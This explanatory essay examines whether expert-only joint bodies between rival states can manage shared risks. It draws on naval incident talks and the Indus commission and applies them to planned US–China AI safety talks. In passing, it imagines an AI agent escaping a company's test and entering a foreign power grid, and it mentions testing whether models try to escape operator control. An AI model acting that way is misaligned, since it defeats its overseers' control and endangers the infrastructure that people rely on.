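# Technical-only joint bodies between rival states: what they can and cannot do about risks from advanced technology

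## What a technical-only joint body is

A technical-only joint body is a recurring group of experts from rival states who may discuss measurement, procedure, safety practice and the facts of incidents, but may not bargain over policy. Governments have used bodies of this kind, or close to it, to work out how to detect nuclear tests, keep warships from colliding and manage a shared river. In each case, both sides faced a danger that neither could control alone, and the dispute behind it continued outside the body.

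The question of whether such a body can do much good came up again in 2026, over artificial intelligence. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said the United States led China by a year or more and that he was "not looking to open it up".

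Seven weeks later the dispute over chips intensified. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, released a rule about data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a fixed amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that same week and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI.

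The two governments are preparing to contact each other about accidents with a technology in which they are competing hard. Can such an arrangement work?

### Three tests

Every joint body has a mandate, the agreed text that sets out who its members are, what they may discuss, what they may decide and to whom they report. The first three of these show how far a body is technical-only.

A joint body meets the membership criterion if its members are chosen for their knowledge of the technology. The Permanent Indus Commission, created by the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, comes close. The treaty divides the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan, and each government appoints one of the commission's two members, ordinarily a senior engineer.

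The talks under the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which cover encounters at sea between the two countries' military ships and aircraft, are a more mixed case. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) listed officials from its own staff, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard at the session it hosted in Honolulu in May 2026. The staff of those organisations know from daily practice how a close encounter goes wrong. Yet an Army colonel who directed the command's Northeast Asia policy led the American delegation when the talks resumed in 2024, according to VOV World, Vietnam's overseas radio service.

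The AI channel has no members yet. The American proposal for it came up at a meeting between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, neither of them a specialist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel would probably need its own technical staff.

The second test is whether the agenda is limited to disagreements that evidence could settle, such as how close two ships came or what a seismometer recorded. American and Russian naval officers have stayed close to that standard in their reviews under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes a session at which they discussed the past year's aircraft intercepts and encounters between their ships in international waters.

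US–Chinese maritime sessions have a wider scope. At the one in Shanghai in November 2026, officers reviewed how both sides had followed an existing set of rules for safe encounters. But China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) gave the purpose as carrying out the consensus of the two heads of state and steadying military relations, and the officers also exchanged views on the "maritime and air security situation". That phrase can cover both the distance between two ships and whether an American ship should be there at all. The colonel who led the American side in 2024 used the occasion to state policy, saying that US forces would go on operating wherever international law allows.

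The third test is the power to decide, and a technical-only body usually has little of it. Its members report findings, agree procedures within a text that governments have already signed, and recommend changes to that text. After the first meeting of the committee that reviews the Incidents at Sea Agreement, both sides saw that they needed a further understanding about nonmilitary ships. Closing the gap the officers had found took a new signed agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides signed a protocol in Washington in May 1973 in which each pledged not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary vessels.

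States can disagree about whether a question is technical. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) explains that, under the Indus treaty, certain technical questions can go to a neutral expert, while disputes can go to a court of arbitration. India is building the Ratle hydroelectric plant on the river Chenab, and Pakistan objects to how much water its reservoir could store. An engineer can calculate that amount, but in 2022 the World Bank, which has a role in appointments under the treaty, named both a neutral expert and the chairman of a court. India argues that the two cannot handle the same issue at once, so it calls the court's ruling illegal.

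Most real bodies pass one or two of these tests, and military officers or diplomats have led many of them. When a body led this way succeeded, its leader's standing with the government at home may have helped, so the success is weak evidence that experts can manage by themselves.

### The main bodies and their present standing

The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Body | Parties | Years | Remit | Present status |
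|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, Geneva | United States, Britain, France, Canada; Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania | 1958 | Methods of detecting nuclear tests | Ended in August 1958 |
| Permanent Indus Commission | India, Pakistan | Since 1960 | River data; questions about carrying out the Indus Waters Treaty | India has held the treaty in abeyance since April 2025 |
| Incidents at Sea reviews | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia) | Since 1972 | Encounters between ships and aircraft | Latest confirmed session May 2021 |
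| Standing Consultative Commission | United States, Soviet Union (later its successor states) | 1972–2002 | Questions about carrying out the arms agreements of 1972 | Defunct |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement talks | United States, China | Since 1998 | Safety of military ships and aircraft | Active; met in Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026 |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | United States, China | 2024; again from 2026 | Risks and benefits of AI; contact about incidents | Agreed in September 2026; next exchange due by November 2026 |

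The Geneva conference met for only one summer, so it was not strictly a recurring body, but its subject was as technical as any in the table.

It is less clear whether the annual US–Russian naval review still takes place. High-level contact between the two militaries stopped in the autumn of 2021, a few months after the Moscow session. CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* reported in February 2026 that they had agreed to restore it, but that agreement concerned senior commanders.

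The legal status of the Indus Waters Treaty no longer matches what happens in practice. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague held on 31 August 2026 that the treaty remains fully in force, and India replied that the court had no jurisdiction.

### Five jobs

Governments may ask a joint body to do any of five things. Many bodies have done more than one.

1. Exchange facts. By mid-2026 Pakistan's Indus commissioner had written to his Indian counterpart four times since April 2025 about changes in the flow of the Chenab, according to Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026).
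2. Agree how to measure. Scientists from both Cold War blocs spent the summer of 1958 in Geneva working out how a network of monitoring stations could detect a nuclear explosion.
3. Carry out agreed procedures. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, naval attachés in Washington and Moscow serve as the route for reports of incidents.
4. Judge compliance. American and Soviet delegates to the Standing Consultative Commission took up each side's complaints that the other was breaking the arms agreements of 1972.
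5. Limit what either side builds. In its August ruling the court in The Hague told India to keep the dam wall at Ratle below certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, as Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) reported.

The list runs roughly from the least to the most demanding tasks for the states involved. Reporting a near-collision does not require a navy to give up any ships, and accepting a common way of reading seismic records does not by itself require a government to give up any tests. Judging compliance is riskier for both states, because a finding may go against one of them. It also mixes technical questions with questions of treaty interpretation. An engineer can say how powerful a radar is, but whether a radar of that power breaks a treaty depends on what the parties meant when they signed.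 Limits on building are central to the rivalry, and a body that negotiates them is no longer technical-only. In the Ratle case, the order came from a court, and India has refused to accept it.

### Basic concepts

A confidence-building measure makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. One example is giving notice of a military exercise. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes such measures as voluntary and non-binding, and includes the US–China AI dialogue and channel among them. Neither the dialogue nor the channel would slow AI development in either country or alter the balance between the two. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is also a confidence-building measure, since it does not limit the size or weaponry of either navy.

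Rival states can resume contact while limits on their weapons lapse. The United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contact in February 2026, as the last treaty limiting their nuclear weapons was expiring.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example through on-site inspections, satellites or seismometers. As Lonergan notes, the AI arrangement has no verification, which would matter in a crisis. Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, broke out of an American company's test and got into a Chinese power grid. Washington could use the channel to say that it was an accident, but when a government cannot check such a message, how far it believes it depends largely on the sender's reputation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*,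 finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. India did this openly when its government said that the Indus treaty would stay in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures" support for cross-border terrorism, which water engineers have no control over. The US–China maritime talks stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Nothing about ship safety had changed in the meantime. A government can also offer technical cooperation to win something on another issue.

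Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts or former officials Track 2. The maritime sessions are Track 1. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met from 1957 onwards, are the best-known case of Track 2. The tracks differ in the participants' authority, and a technical-only mandate limits the subject matter, so the two need not go together. Serving officers on a Track 1 body may be allowed to discuss only radio frequencies, while retired generals at a Track 2 meeting can discuss grand strategy because they commit nobody.

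Dual-use knowledge or equipment has military uses as well as safety or civilian ones. Advanced chips are the familiar example, but safety methods can also be dual-use. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release. A test that shows whether a model can break into a hospital's network helps the model's developer decide what to block, but a military can also use it to judge how good a weapon it has.

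Dual use is one reason a measure that one government takes for safety can alarm another. The general problem is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. One state takes a step to protect itself. Its rival can see the step but not the intention, so it has to plan for the worse reading and takes precautions, which the first state then reads as hostile. Missile defence is the standard example. It protects a country's cities, but it also makes it safer for that country to strike first, because fewer of the enemy's surviving missiles would get through. A more reliable AI system raises a similar worry, since commanders are more willing to use a weapon they trust.

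Both governments' conduct in November 2026 fits the pattern. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports an interview in which Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks, and defended the curbs on chips and remote access. Beijing sees those curbs as an attempt to hold China back, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response. Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that this had nothing to do with competition.

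## The case for keeping a joint body technical

People who favour a strictly technical mandate expect this suspicion to last. They think two governments can still reduce a shared danger if each sends people who settle questions by evidence and both keep their other disputes out of the body's work.

### The argument step by step

Experts from rival states can work through a technical disagreement by testing. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory test the same AI model for skill at breaking into computer networks, and one finds it far more capable than the other does. The two teams can compare how many attempts each gave the model, which tools it had and how they scored partial successes, then run the test again. They may still disagree, but they know what kind of result would change their minds. Two diplomats arguing over whether the company should have released the model have no such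 procedure.

A narrow remit leaves the delegates little to trade. If export licences and Taiwan are outside the mandate, the Chinese side cannot ask for chips in return for a test result, and the American side cannot hold back a result to win something on Taiwan. A government can still cancel the meeting, but linking issues within it becomes difficult. A narrow remit also limits what either side might give away by accident. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that the risks and benefits of working with a rival depend on the area, which is a reason to choose topics one at a time instead of accepting or refusing cooperation as a whole.

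Privacy also makes it easier to correct mistakes. When a ship's captain has taken a foolish risk, his government has good reason to deny it in public, since an admission would embarrass ministers at home and give the rival something to quote. In a closed session, an admiral can listen to the complaint, look at the photographs and later change the orders without anyone having to announce a mistake.

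Repeated meetings also create habits. Most officers and civil servants stay in service when a president leaves office, so the next government inherits a list of contacts, a shared vocabulary and a scheduled meeting, all of which are easier to use than to replace.

These steps depend on one another. Officers who meet every year without a shared method for judging near-collisions will repeat their complaints, and a shared method is of little use if each session turns into a negotiation about something else.

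### Where the theory comes from

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in Britain, gave the idea its classic form in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. Other writers were then planning a stronger League of Nations or a federation of states. Mitrany thought such plans required governments to give up, at the outset, the sovereignty they were least willing to lose. He proposed starting with needs that already crossed borders, such as railways, shipping and aviation, and creating an international agency for each. Countries would join the agencies they needed, and each agency's powers would depend on its task. As people came to rely on these services, they would have more to lose from war.

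This theory, functionalism, was part of a wider movement. According to the academic website E-International Relations, British and American internationalists pressed states between 1920 and 1950 to hand aviation and atomic energy over to international agencies. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist scholar of the period, also supported functionalism, although he held that states pursue power above all. He recommended Mitrany's book in 1965 and wrote the introduction to a new edition.

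Mitrany wanted his agencies to run things and eventually replace the system of separate states. A technical-only body runs nothing, so its supporters borrow only his claim that rivals can separate an interest they share from the interests that divide them.

Critics have long thought Mitrany naive about separating technical work from politics, because he assumed that nobody would contest what the technocrats decided. *International functionalism and democracy* partly defends him, arguing that he added this assumption to the underlying logic and that a functionalist can drop it. Dropping it is sensible for rival states, since India and Pakistan, for example, cannot agree even on who should rule on their dispute over the reservoir at Ratle.

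Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, turned functionalism into a theory of how cooperation grows. He and Leon Lindberg developed this theory, now called neofunctionalism, in response to the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries pooled those two industries in the 1950s, and the European Economic Community that followed (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009, *Neofunctionalism*). Its central idea is spillover. A common market in coal works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, so governments that have agreed about coal end up negotiating freight rates. Companies and trade unions start to lobby the new institutions as well as their own ministries. Haas expected economic cooperation to lead to political cooperation over time. His *International Integration* (1961) asked whether the techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could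 work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, and at the United Nations.

His son, Peter Haas, looked at the experts themselves. In *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things: values that motivate them, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for deciding whether a claim is valid, and a practical project. One of his cases is the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. They wanted to prevent harm, thought that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the layer, accepted the same kinds of measurement as proof, and pressed governments to phase the chemicals out.

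Haas used the beliefs about causes to tell such a community from a lobby. If new evidence undermined those beliefs, he expected the community's members to withdraw from the policy debate and a lobby to carry on. In the politics of whaling, for instance, he separated the scientists who studied whales from whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners.

In Haas's account, experts gain influence because leaders facing an unfamiliar danger may not know what their own interest is, and it often takes a crisis to make them ask. Most theories of international relations assume instead that a state knows what it wants, and address only whether it can get it. The experts describe causes and likely consequences, and the leaders use this to work out what they want. When experts in two countries give the same description, the two governments may adopt compatible policies without either forcing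 the other. If experts also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, the cooperation can continue after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

For a technical-only body between rivals, the most relevant case in that special issue is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces the idea of arms control to an American community of scientists and strategists. Nobody had experience of a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations about one rested on these experts' theories and models. The experts held that neither side would strike first if both could be sure of striking back, and that large missile defences would weaken this restraint. Soviet leaders disagreed at first. Premier Alexei Kosygin defended missile defence as a way of saving lives when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. Five years later the Soviet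 Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. In Adler's account, the American government adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet side.

This is good evidence that expert ideas can spread between rival states, but weaker evidence for a technical-only mandate. The ideas were about strategy, they spread partly through unofficial meetings such as Pugwash, and ordinary negotiators had to turn them into a treaty. Soviet leaders may also have signed because they feared losing a race in missile defences to a richer country, whatever they thought of American theory.

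*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s, covers a later network of scientists and strategists who supported three types of joint programme on arms control and nonproliferation. Many of the programmes eventually faltered. In most other explanations, high politics and changing national interests caused the failures. If those explanations are right, experts found it easier to start cooperation than to protect it.

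### The version for AI

Peter Haas expects leaders to turn to experts after a shock, and the latest attempt at US–China talks on AI fits that pattern. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold a governmental dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander published their proposal for the dialogue in July through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

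The proposed dialogue would be a regular exchange between specialists in the main government agencies, without negotiation. Each side would describe how it identifies, assesses and reduces a short list of risks. Much of the discussion would cover tests before release, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rest would cover ways to make a model do what its users intend and to keep it inside a safe environment.

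Most of their agenda choices are about what to leave out. In the table below, open-source models are models that anyone can download and modify.

| Subject | Place in the talks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Core topic | Both sides can treat the risk as a technical problem |
| Errors that could damage critical infrastructure, such as defective code | Core topic | Both sides can treat the risk as a technical problem |
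| Security of open-source models | Suitable as a research problem | Users can alter a model without its developer's knowledge, so the developer's safeguards may not last |
| Pressure on China to restrict open-source models | Off the table | Beijing would see an attempt to weaken its companies, and Washington does not restrict its own |
| Chinese access to leading US models | Off the table | No American government could easily agree to it now |
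| Export controls on chips | Off the table | Any talks about them should proceed separately |
| Red lines and limits on releases | Perhaps later | The two sides need a minimum of trust first |

Under the exclusions, China could not use the talks to get chips, and the United States could not use them to limit what Chinese models can do. On these grounds, MacCarthy and Schonander reject two plans as too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on AI development in both countries. Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow for a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens. The incident channel the two governments agreed to in September resembles that commitment.

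Keeping politics off the agenda can also exclude useful remedies. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to the newest American models might help Chinese institutions defend their networks, but they leave it out because the subject is too contentious in Washington.

In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Advocates of a technical-only body see this as a model for what its talks might produce. They think each government already wanted human control for its own reasons. The two sides negotiated when and where to affirm it, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

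MacCarthy and Schonander credit Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with the name for this approach, "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan (2026) later set it out in full in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI industry because it thinks its own security requires this, whatever the other does.

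In an arms-control bargain, each side gives up something it would rather keep on condition that the other does too, so each has a reason to cheat and a need to check. In parallel action, a government that neglects its safety tests endangers its own country as well as others, so it has a reason to run them without a bargain. The lack of verification in the AI arrangement matters less, because neither side's next step depends on a promise from the other.

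Under this scheme, a joint body can still help each side with what it is already trying to do, for example by sharing ways to test whether a model helps to design a dangerous germ or tries to escape its operator's control. It can also show each government what the other is doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders on both sides will assume that the rival is ignoring safety to win.

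Sheehan wants each government to gain confidence in how well the other understands the technology and its dangers, though he does not expect them to trust each other. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans cannot simply believe them. But over a long technical discussion, they can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Such preparation does not guarantee that the other government will act, but Sheehan thinks that knowing about it, along with a sober view of that government's interests, helps to predict what it might do.

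He also firmly opposes linking safety to other issues, because a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

Parallel action is limited to measures that are worth taking alone. A company that checks whether its model can break out of a test environment benefits even if no rival does the same. A government that holds back a powerful model for six months of extra testing may lose ground unless its rival also waits, and parallel action gives neither government a reason to take that risk. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus for now, and he concedes that his approach may prove insufficient.

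Daniel Castro, of the American think tank ITIF, similarly argues that the United States and China can do joint research, report incidents and red-team AI models without having the same laws. Writing in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, he limited the subject for cooperation to harms that cross borders. Each country can deal alone with a faulty self-driving car that hurts people in Shenzhen or San Francisco, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone.

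China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a discussion at Brookings in October. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each side must disclose. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

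### Two objections and the replies

The weakest idea this view takes from functionalism is spillover, the expectation that technical cooperation will lead to political cooperation. It ran into trouble even among allies with strong reasons to cooperate. In July 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from meetings of the European Economic Community in a dispute over farm finance and the power of its institutions. France stayed away for seven months and returned after the other members had in effect accepted that a government could block a decision touching its vital interests. De Gaulle wanted a Europe of states, and *The Myth of Eurosclerosis* (2009) describes this "empty chair" crisis as the climax of his effort to uphold their authority over the European Commission's. Hoffmann (1966) argued in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* that the nation-state was plainly alive and well.

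A decade later the theory's founder, Ernst Haas, called theories of regional integration "obsolescent" because governments no longer behaved as the theories assumed (*Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, 1976). One assumption was that a government torn between its regional partners and outsiders would favour its partners. Rival states start with the opposite preference. If Washington had to choose between an understanding with Beijing and its ties with Tokyo, few people would expect it to choose Beijing.

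Defenders of the theory reply that European integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, when the members set out to complete their single market, and that scholars returned to neofunctionalism as a result. This is weaker support than it seems for applying the theory to a commission of experts from two rival states, because the commission has no staff whose job is to press for more integration, as the European institutions did.

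A better reply is that the modest case for technical talks does not depend on cooperation spreading to other issues. Officers who prevent collisions have done something useful even if they never bring their governments closer. But anyone who makes this reply has to stop promising that technical talks will soften the rivalry, and not everyone does. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, hope that confidence might eventually permit talk of red lines, and that the dialogue might grow into a global institution, as long as it never regulates.

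Experts are also employees, whose government chooses them as delegates, writes their instructions and decides on their promotion. Peter Haas acknowledged that even if scientists inside a bureaucracy share a faith in scientific method, this does not guarantee their solidarity or free them from institutional pressures. Studies of earlier technical cooperation had found that governments gave up autonomy no more readily there than in security, and became less willing to do so as they recognized the political drawbacks. Foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that intruded on their responsibilities. Haas thought the cases his own contributors studied showed a similar limit, since the distribution of power between states still shaped how far any state followed expert advice.

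Supporters of technical bodies can answer that experts do not need to be independent to be useful. A delegate under instructions can refuse to sign a report, but he will find it harder to deny what a recording shows when his colleagues can read it as well as he can. Because he works for his ministry, he can also take what he has learned back to it. The American arms controllers mattered because their government took up their ideas. Haas argued that even when leaders consult experts for political cover, the experts may move policy in a direction the leaders did not intend.

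The reply is strongest while leaders are still unsure what they want. AI may be at that stage, but Haas's theory also requires experts to agree about causes, and on AI much of that agreement is missing. Sheehan writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. There are signs that an expert community is forming. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The increase shows that more people are working on the problem, but not that they would accept the same evidence as their American counterparts.

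### What the view predicts

If experts' shared standards influence their conclusions, delegates from rival states should sometimes accept findings that their own governments dislike. If experts agreed on minor matters but split by nationality whenever the answer could harm their governments' interests, that would be strong evidence against this influence. The 1958 Geneva meeting, where scientists discussed how to detect nuclear tests, is an early case to check.

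Narrow bodies should also survive political quarrels better than broad ones. The suspension of the US–China maritime talks in 2022 is a possible counterexample, although their agenda was never purely technical. Comparing narrow bodies with broad ones can mislead, because governments tend to give narrow mandates to problems that were already easier. The fairest test is to compare the same body before and after a crisis, with its remit unchanged.

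The benefits of privacy are harder to see from outside, because a government that corrects itself quietly leaves little evidence. If private reviews work, dangerous encounters should become less frequent or less serious while the rivalry stays just as intense.

Under parallel action, each government should keep improving its safety practice even when the other falls behind, without asking for anything in return. If Beijing offers stricter testing in exchange for chips, or Washington drops a precaution because China has not matched it, safety has become something to bargain over, and a body that is not allowed to bargain will have little influence on the outcome.

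## The case that rivalry decides the outcome

Sceptics doubt that rival governments can separate a shared danger from their rivalry. A government decides what its experts may reveal, and which of their findings to accept, partly by asking which side would gain more. If so, knowledgeable delegates and private meetings will not change much.

### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a government may turn down an agreement that would benefit it, even if it is sure that the other side would keep every promise. No authority stands above states to protect them, so a partner that gains more from a deal today may use the advantage against them later. Verification can help detect cheating, which people who are hopeful about cooperation tend to worry about most, but it does not address the concern that the partner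 will gain more.

The Dutch political scientist Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's claim that a state's fundamental goal is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Grieco put this concern into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco thought k was always above zero, though lower between allies than between enemies.

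Suppose two countries could share a method of testing AI models before release. The method is worth 4 to country A and 6 to country B, which has more models to test. The gap of 2 is a disadvantage for A, so its U is 4 − 2k, and an advantage for B, so its U is 6 + 2k.

| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Value to A, which gains 4 | Value to B, which gains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
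| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | −2 | 12 |

Once k exceeds 2, A refuses a method that would make its own models safer. In general, a state refuses when k exceeds V / (W − V), so the threshold falls as the gains become more unequal. With gains of 4 and 5, A would refuse only once k passed 4, but with gains of 4 and 12, it would refuse once k passed 0.5.

A could still accept if B compensated it for the unequal gains. If B gave A something worth 1, each country would end up with 5, and both would agree whatever the value of k. Trade negotiators routinely even out deals this way. Delegates to a technical-only body cannot, because anything they might offer lies outside their mandate. Supporters of a narrow mandate like this restriction, but it also prevents delegates from correcting a lopsided exchange.

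### When the gap matters

Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, but under his formula a state can still cooperate in some of those cases. Lieshout applied the formula to a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60. If k, the state's sensitivity to the gap in gains, is 0.7, then its utility U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because U is above zero, the state joins even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

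Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance. This objection matters for a joint body, which exists to deal with a danger. Suppose the testing method would leave A at 4 and B at 6, and that without it an accident would leave each at −5. If k is 3, A values the method at −2 and doing without it at −5, so A accepts the method.

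To answer this, a sceptic has to show that the accident is unlikely or that each country can prevent it alone. Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel gives the sceptic some unintended support, because a government that can do more for itself loses less by refusing to share.

Another reply comes from Snidal (1991), who accepted in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less when more states compete. The testing method example shows why if it includes a third country, C, which worries A as much as B does and has no share in the method. By accepting, A falls 2 behind B but moves 4 ahead of C. If A refuses in order to hold B back, it gives up its gain on C.

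In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later traced the result to two other assumptions that he thought were wrong.

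Even if Snidal is right, his argument gives little reason for optimism about AI, because he agrees with Grieco about contests between two states and AI is close to being one. The United States and China together account for the majority of global advances in the field, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025).

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell asked why a state should care if a rival gains more from a deal. He used a simple game to show that states with the same preferences will act differently under different constraints, the most important of which is the cost of force. A state has good reason to refuse a deal that favours a rival if the rival could use its lead to attack profitably, but it can accept if war would be too costly for the rival whatever its lead. Grieco found Powell's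 model constructive, but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about unequal gains.

A lead is dangerous partly because the state that holds it cannot bind itself never to use it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) criticises both camps for saying too little about how it works between states. If Washington could make a believable promise never to use its AI lead against China, Beijing could worry less about the size of that lead, but nobody has worked out how to make such a promise.

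Powell's version is the most useful for judging joint bodies. Nobody can observe k directly, and if the only sign that it was high is that a state refused to cooperate, the explanation is circular. Engineers can at least partly judge whether a rival could turn a shared method into military strength. A better way of recording near-collisions at sea gives neither navy much military advantage, but a better way of scoring a model's skill at hacking might. How often shared safety methods have actually helped a rival is a historical question.

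### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued from the history of arms control that the more strongly nations are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Friendly nations will readily agree to limits but have little use for them. The arms control researcher Sibylle Bauer summarizes his paradox by saying that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible".

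Gray's view still has defenders, especially at the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank he helped to found. In August, the institute (2026) restated that arms control must fail between politically hostile states, above all when the opponent is authoritarian. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by the institute's press, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that Americans wrongly assume that their opponents share their goals and that patience and common sense can therefore settle deep disagreements.

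Gray was writing about limits on weapons, and a technical-only body sets none. Bauer thinks arms control is still useful partly because it has come to include gentler measures, such as exchanges of information. But a sceptic can extend the paradox to these measures too. After an accident, a government would need to explain what its system did and who had authorised it, and in a hostile relationship those are the details it most wants to hide.

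Trachtenberg's point about goals also applies to some safety talks. A joint body on collisions is based on the assumption that both sides want fewer of them. A government that orders its pilots to fly dangerously close to a rival's patrols to discourage them is using the risk of collision as a tool. It may be happy to discuss radio procedures while the close passes continue.

But hostility can also make governments want safety measures more. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Both still wanted to prevail over the other, but they were also more afraid of a war that neither had chosen. Gray's paradox applies best to weapons that a state expects to use on purpose, and less well to accidents, which a state may fear more as relations get worse.

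The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* answers the paradox differently, arguing that pursuing restraint can itself create or strengthen good political relations. If restraint and good relations each help produce the other, Gray was wrong to treat good relations as a precondition. The same work warns that restraint must now be pursued among several pairs and trios of unequal nuclear states, rather than between two superpowers as in the Cold War. By contrast, Snidal's reasoning suggests that additional competitors should make cooperation easier.

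The paradox is also hard to test, because when enemies reach an agreement, anyone can say that they must have been less hostile than they looked. A fair test needs a measure of hostility that does not depend on whether the states reached an agreement.

### Who draws the technical line

Leaving politics out of a joint body's remit requires someone to decide what counts as politics, and rivals have reason to disagree.

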